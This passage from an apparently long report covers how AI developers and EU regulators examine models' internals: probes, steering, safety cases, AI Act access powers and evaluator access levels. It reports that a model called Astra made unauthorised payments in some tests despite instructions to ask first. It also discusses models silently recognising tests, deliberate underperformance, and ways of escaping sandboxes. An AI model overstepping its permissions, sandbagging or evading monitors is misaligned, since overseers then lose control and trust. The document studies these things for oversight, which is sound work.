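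The Indian Express lists some of the guidelines:

- People and AI agents check the training tasks, and graders penalise models that exploit flaws in them.
- Developers track how often a model recognises tests and set thresholds at which they stop.
- Developers attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models work, to find ways out.
- Nobody can alter the records of what an agent did.
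- A live monitor can alert staff and pause a training run automatically.

Rules like the threshold for recognising tests are hard to write. If a developer counts only the recognition that a model writes in its chain of thought, a model that recognises tests silently will pass. This is a practical concern because Astra tends to write less. A developer could add a probe for recognition, but checking the probe would require examples of silent recognition, which the developer has no sure way of identifying.

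By November, OpenAI was using safety cases itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once people use the model for real work, its training and the limits on its access matter more. Later that month, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models may become before safeguards catch up. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

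These proposals do not cover the products that hospitals and banks use. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. An earlier proposal for AI developers, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), leaves out companies that build products on someone else's model. A hospital could cite the developer's safety case in its own, but would still need evidence that the assistant reports allergies correctly in that hospital's notes.

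### How far to trust evidence from internals

A probe can work well on the examples its developer used and fail on others. Suppose a developer trains a probe for allergies on complete sentences such as "The patient is allergic to penicillin". A hospital's notes may contain only "NKDA", short for "no known drug allergies", or a list copied from another system with the headings missing. The probe's score on the original sentences doesn't show how well it will work on these notes. When Taylor and colleagues tried to detect models that were deliberately underperforming, their probes gave a useful signal for one model and none for the other. Developers can reduce this risk by testing a probe on each new kind of text, but they have to know which kinds their customers will send.

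The features that a sparse autoencoder finds can also mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, lists instability among the method's known problems, because training the autoencoder twice from different random starting points can produce different features. If a feature labelled "recognises a test" appears in only one version, a developer has less reason to treat it as a real part of how the model works. Even a stable feature may not affect behaviour, which is why Anthropic's check includes steering as well as finding a direction.

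Barez and colleagues also list false confidence as a risk of this research, since people may trust an explanation that is partial or wrong. If a model has several ways of recognising tests, a developer that suppresses only one and sees little change might wrongly conclude that the model behaves the same in tests and in use. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that prompt tests miss. They cite recent calls for researchers to make claims that others can test and reproduce.

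Outsiders can't easily reproduce the developers' own results. Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude require access that Anthropic controls, unlike CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1. Researchers could try the same method on an open model, which would show whether it works in general but not whether Anthropic's figures are right. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's agreement to let in four outside assessors, one of which, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

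### Whether the checks cover hospital and bank products

None of the checks described above examined the internals of a hospital's or a bank's product. Anthropic ran its steering experiments on general Claude models, and OpenAI put the health questions in its monitorability tests to Astra itself, without a hospital's instructions or patient records. Astra's system card also reports a prompt test of the general model on HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks for clinicians, where it scored 64.7 out of 100, up from 60.5 for Sol.

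The result closest to banking comes from simulated office work in which Astra could make payments by mistake. Even when instructed to ask for approval first, it made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of tests, compared with 7.4% for Sol. OpenAI deliberately made these tests confusing, so ordinary work should produce fewer such errors. These results describe Astra's actions, not what in the model led to them.

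Software firms have somewhat better evidence, because the replayed Codex tasks came from a product that programmers use. But those programmers worked at OpenAI, which considers the results more informative about its own use of Astra than about its customers' use.

The results of these checks on a model may not hold for a product built on it. A bank's instructions and documents change the model's activations, so a direction that signals "this is a test" in a chat may not do so in a loan application. In Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment, a model treated two groups of applicants equally under one set of instructions but very differently under another. A developer that had examined the model only under the first set could have missed the unequal treatment.

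A developer and a hospital could run the check together. The hospital would supply 1,000 past cases, with names removed, and the exact instructions its assistant uses. The developer would run the cases twice, once normally and once with the model's test recognition suppressed. Clinicians would then compare the omissions in the two sets of summaries without knowing which was which. Even if they found none, the true omission rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. But a large difference between the sets would show that the hospital's earlier prompt tests had been too favourable.

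## Who outside the developer may examine a model's internals

A developer can refuse to run such a check with a hospital. Public authorities have more power, at least in the European Union, where the AI Act gives three kinds of outsider some right to see a model or its records. Market surveillance authorities check products already on sale. Notified bodies, which are independent organisations, assess some products before sale. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, the EU's term for foundation models.

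### What the AI Act allows

The Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. They can also request the source code, but only if it is "necessary to assess the conformity" of the system with the Act's requirements and checks based on the data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

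Source code doesn't include the model's weights, and Article 74 doesn't mention weights or activations. The program that runs a language model can be fairly short, and it shows only how the layers connect. The code of the product around the model may be more useful to an authority, because it may include the model's instructions, which can affect how fairly the model treats applicants.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, notified bodies can get access to "the training and trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters". Parameters include the weights, so a notified body could fit probes, steer the model or compare it with an earlier version. But it must give reasons for its request, and it gets this access only "after all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted" and have proved insufficient.

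The word "reasonable" makes it harder for a developer to argue that other means are never exhausted, since a tester can always send more prompts. A notified body that wanted assurance of fewer than one dangerous omission per million summaries could fairly call prompt testing insufficient, because checking enough summaries would take people more than a century of working time. The body would still have to explain what it expected to learn from the model's weights.

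The European Commission has the widest powers, but they apply to general-purpose models, not the products built on them. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is meeting its obligations, if the Office does not already have enough information, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers on the scale of the whole EU. The Office may start with a structured dialogue about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

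*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lists the access that the European Commission can demand. The list includes model weights, the computers that host the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", which would cover probing and steering. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, if this suits the purpose of the evaluation. It doesn't have to exhaust prompt testing first.

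The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' work. Otherwise, the developer could read the test prompts and train its next model to do well on them.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. However, an evaluation of systemic risks is unlikely to reveal that a hospital's assistant leaves out allergies.

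### A credit-scoring system

Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. For nearly every use on that list, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. The Act therefore doesn't require anyone outside the provider to examine a credit-scoring model before a bank starts using it.

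Once the system is in use, the bank's national financial supervisor normally acts as the market surveillance authority. If it suspects that the system marks down people who receive disability benefits, it can look for such applicants in the training and test data, then submit pairs of applications that differ only in the benefit. If the two applications in a pair get different results, the supervisor has its evidence and doesn't need the source code. The restriction on source code would matter more if the supervisor wanted to know why the results differed.

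A bank may be unable to answer questions about a model it rents. According to Mishcon de Reya, a supervisor that has made every appropriate effort to get the information can ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever it considers relevant. This gives the supervisor information about the model but not access to it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the AI Office responsible for supervising a foundation model's developer if it sells a credit-scoring system built on its own model. The AI Office can order the developer to provide access to the system and explain it, and can inspect the developer's premises in the EU. A bank that uses the system stays under national supervision.

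Under the Omnibus, a body that enforces equality law can ask the market surveillance authority for the information and documents it needs if it suspects that a lender's system discriminates. The authority must request them from the provider or the bank if necessary. This provision doesn't mention the model's internals either.

The high-risk rules for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to follow these rules. Replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change. Rewording its instructions might not, although Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment shows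 that different wording can change who gets a loan.

### A medical device

Under the EU AI Act, a medical device that contains AI is generally high-risk if device law already requires a notified body to assess it. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) reports that the Omnibus kept this rule. From 2 August 2028, the device's usual assessment will also cover the Act's requirements.

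The notified body has much more access than a bank's supervisor has before launch. It can see the full training, validation and testing data, whereas the FDA's proposed master files would describe only where the data came from. It can demand more tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can visit the provider's development sites, and it must carry out periodic audits. As a last resort, it can ask for the trained model.

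Suppose the maker of a device that summarises charts and recommends drug doses never tested it on one clinic's old note template. The notified body can ask for that test or run it itself, without examining the model's internals. It would have a better reason to ask for the model's weights if it suspected someone had tampered with the model after training, because it could compare those weights with the originals.

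A device maker that rents its model has no weights to hand over, so the notified body would also need the developer's cooperation. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the system must be retrained before the maker can apply again. But a maker can't retrain someone else's foundation model, so it is unclear how the rule would work.

The rules for devices may change before they apply. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but the Council, which represents national governments, kept both sets of rules. The industry now hopes to change this when the EU revises its device law. According to Taylor Wessing, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 which parts of the AI Act device makers can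 skip because device law protects patients equally well.

If a hospital's chart-summary assistant isn't legally a medical device, this procedure doesn't apply to it. A general coding agent isn't on the list of high-risk uses either, so a software firm has to rely mainly on the Commission's supervision of the underlying model.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains in more detail how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code is voluntary and has limited legal effect, and signing it doesn't create a presumption that a developer complies with the Act.

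Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe its provisions on outside evaluators. One of them is Stephen Casper, the lead author of the 2024 paper that argued for more than query access. The Code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it precisely. It is most specific about three things:

- **Versions without safeguards.** Outsiders who monitor a model after release should get the versions with the fewest safety measures. If a model refuses to explain how to break into a hospital's network, a tester can't tell whether it is unable or merely unwilling.
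- **Reasoning text.** The same outsiders should be able to read the chain of thought.
- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

The Code is weaker on activations. As Charnock and colleagues read it, developers may provide them, along with special kinds of fine-tuning, to reduce the risk that a model hides what it can do. The Code also covers only systemic risks, which Charnock and colleagues take to include weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI, so it wouldn't apply to an unfair loan assessment.

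To make "appropriate" more concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, chain of thought, versions without safeguards, copies saved during training | Instructions, topics excluded from training, statements about the developer's own tests, how well safety filters work | At least 20 business days |
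| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, probabilities of output words, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Tool settings, detailed methods behind the developer's test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

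The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when a model is much more capable than earlier ones or its release depends on the results. It matches AL1 to what the Code calls "best practice" and treats it as the minimum for developers who sign the Code. But its evidence shows that developers have given evaluators less than this minimum. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo later had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

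Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate results, but the experiments with planted flaws only partly support this. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, the most useful method was fine-tuning on a correct answer, which AL2 already allows. In Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, the best tools used prompts. However, evaluators would need AL3 to suppress a model's recognition of tests by steering, as Anthropic does. AL2 therefore seems the better first demand, and Charnock and colleagues consider it "clearly within reach" for the leading developers.

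### Access by invitation

Outsiders have mostly examined leading models at the developers' invitation. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet worked with full access to the internals of a model with unpublished weights. OpenAI has since agreed to embed four outside assessors, one of which, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

Invited reviewers can find serious faults, as METR and Redwood Research did in OpenAI's monitoring. But without a legal power to inspect, they depend on the developer for the access they need to check whether a fault has been fixed. The developer can also choose who reviews its models.

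The table compares these arrangements.

| Who looks | At what | Binding on the developer or provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's supervisor, after launch | Documents and data; source code if other checks aren't enough | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Notified body, before a device goes on sale and in later audits | Documents and data; the trained model as a last resort | Yes, from August 2028 |
| European Commission or experts it appoints | A general-purpose model, including its weights and activations | Yes, since August 2026 |
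| Evaluators under the Code of Practice | Outputs, reasoning text and versions without safeguards; perhaps activations | Only through the developer's choice to sign |
| Evaluators under the three access levels | From outputs (AL1) to activations and gradients (AL3) | No, this is a proposal |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Includes model internals, in Goodfire's case | No law requires it |

In the US, neither the FDA's proposed master files nor the OCC's framework for bank examiners would give officials access to a model's internals.

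### Theft of weights and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about outside access. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and even partial access can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which evaluators could work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to output words.

This is possible because of how a model calculates those probabilities. Its last layer turns a list of $d$ activations, $h$, into a score for each of $V$ possible next words or word pieces:

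$$z = Wh,$$

where $W$ is a table of weights with $V$ rows and $d$ columns. Suppose $V$ is 100,000 and $d$ is 8,000. However many score lists an evaluator collects, no more than 8,000 of them can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those. An evaluator who collects 10,000 lists can therefore discover that $d$ is 8,000. The probabilities carry almost the same information as the scores. A competitor might like to know this number, but it is far less valuable than the weights. With activations and gradients, evaluators might be able to reconstruct some of the weights too.

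Most of the proposed safeguards let evaluators work with the model without taking a copy. In one arrangement, the weights stay on the developer's servers and evaluators send their analyses there. A notified body could send a probe and 1,000 patient notes, and receive one score per note. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. If the server sends evaluators at most one megabyte a day, which is plenty for probe scores, copying the model would take about 550 years.

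A limit on volume doesn't protect secrets that fit in a sentence, such as a prompt that defeats a safety filter. Evaluators who work for several developers might also accidentally tell one what they learned at another. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other industries: confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, supervised rooms for reading documents, and records of everything an evaluator does.

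Keeping such records can conflict with the Commission's power to switch off logging. A developer needs a log to find out who leaked something, but would also see from it what the evaluators tested. An independent party could keep the log and open it only after a suspected leak. The Commission already requires its experts to maintain security protocols and protect business secrets.

More advanced tools include secure enclaves, which are sealed-off computing environments, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues think these tools will probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

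### Cost and the shortage of auditors

Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The evaluation can also become outdated if the developer changes the model during the 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards, so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate everything each time. They conclude that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks, partly because developers already pay for outside assessments that no law requires. Those assessments involved less access than AL3, so they are weak evidence that AL3 would be worthwhile.

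The shortage of people who can do this work may be harder to solve. Three evaluators working eight hours a day for 20 business days have 480 hours in total. Taylor and colleagues' team had extensive access and spent about half that time, but correctly judged only two of five models. A notified body with little experience of language models would probably do no better, even with access to the weights.

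The Commission's independence rules make recruitment even harder. When it appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but many of the people who know how to examine a leading model's internals have worked for a developer. The Commission can also draw on a standing list of experts or on its own scientific panel.

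Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may also assess the AI in them, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They must state which types of AI they are competent to assess, and generative AI is a separate category. This should stop a body that knows only X-ray classifiers from certifying a conversational device, but it may also leave few bodies able to certify such devices when the rules begin six months after that deadline.

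### What a hospital or bank can obtain by contract

The Omnibus strengthens the position of companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model. Such a company and the model's supplier must specify in writing the "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the company needs to comply with the Act, and either can be fined for failing to do so. This duty takes effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for credit scoring and August 2028 for medical devices.

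A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system on a rented model is the provider, so it can insist on such an agreement. It could reasonably demand a list of the model's known failures, the developer's test results and a stable version to test. It would have more trouble getting activations, because the developer could argue that the bank doesn't need them to comply. If the bank buys a finished system, the agreement is between the vendor and the model's developer, so the bank would have to ask the vendor for a copy or negotiate its own terms.

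If a bank turns a general assistant into a credit-scoring system, the original supplier has to provide documentation, explain the assistant's known limitations and ways it can fail, and give the bank technical access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not turn its assistant into a high-risk system, and a sentence in the terms of service might be enough.

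Hospitals and banks have to negotiate for anything beyond this. Four requests would be useful without requiring the developer to hand over its weights:

- **Probabilities of output words.** These would help a hospital search for wording that leads to dangerous answers.
- **Notice and time before an update.** The old version should stay available until the hospital has repeated its own tests on the new one.
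- **Outside evaluations.** The developer should show the customer any reports it can share, including which version the evaluators saw and for how long.
- **Analyses on the customer's cases.** The developer runs these on its own servers and returns only the results.

A hospital that wants to know how often a model's summaries omit allergies could ask the developer to use Angell and colleagues' method of estimating rare outputs. The hospital would supply 1,000 notes with names removed. The developer would steer the model towards omitting allergies, generate 500 summaries of each note, and correct the estimate for the steering. This would take 500,000 summaries, compared with 10 million if the developer generated 10,000 per note without steering. Another language model would have to grade them, with clinicians checking a sample. Angell and colleagues didn't test the method on omissions, so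 the developer would first have to show that it works for them.

A large hospital group might get such terms, while a small clinic probably wouldn't. Clinics could negotiate together or share the cost of one auditor. A hospital that runs a model with published weights doesn't need anyone's permission to examine the internals.

A bank or device maker that builds on a general-purpose model can also complain to the AI Office if it believes the developer is breaking the Act. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must let the complainant comment before closing them without a penalty. But it has to protect the developer's business secrets, so the complainant may learn the outcome without seeing the evidence.
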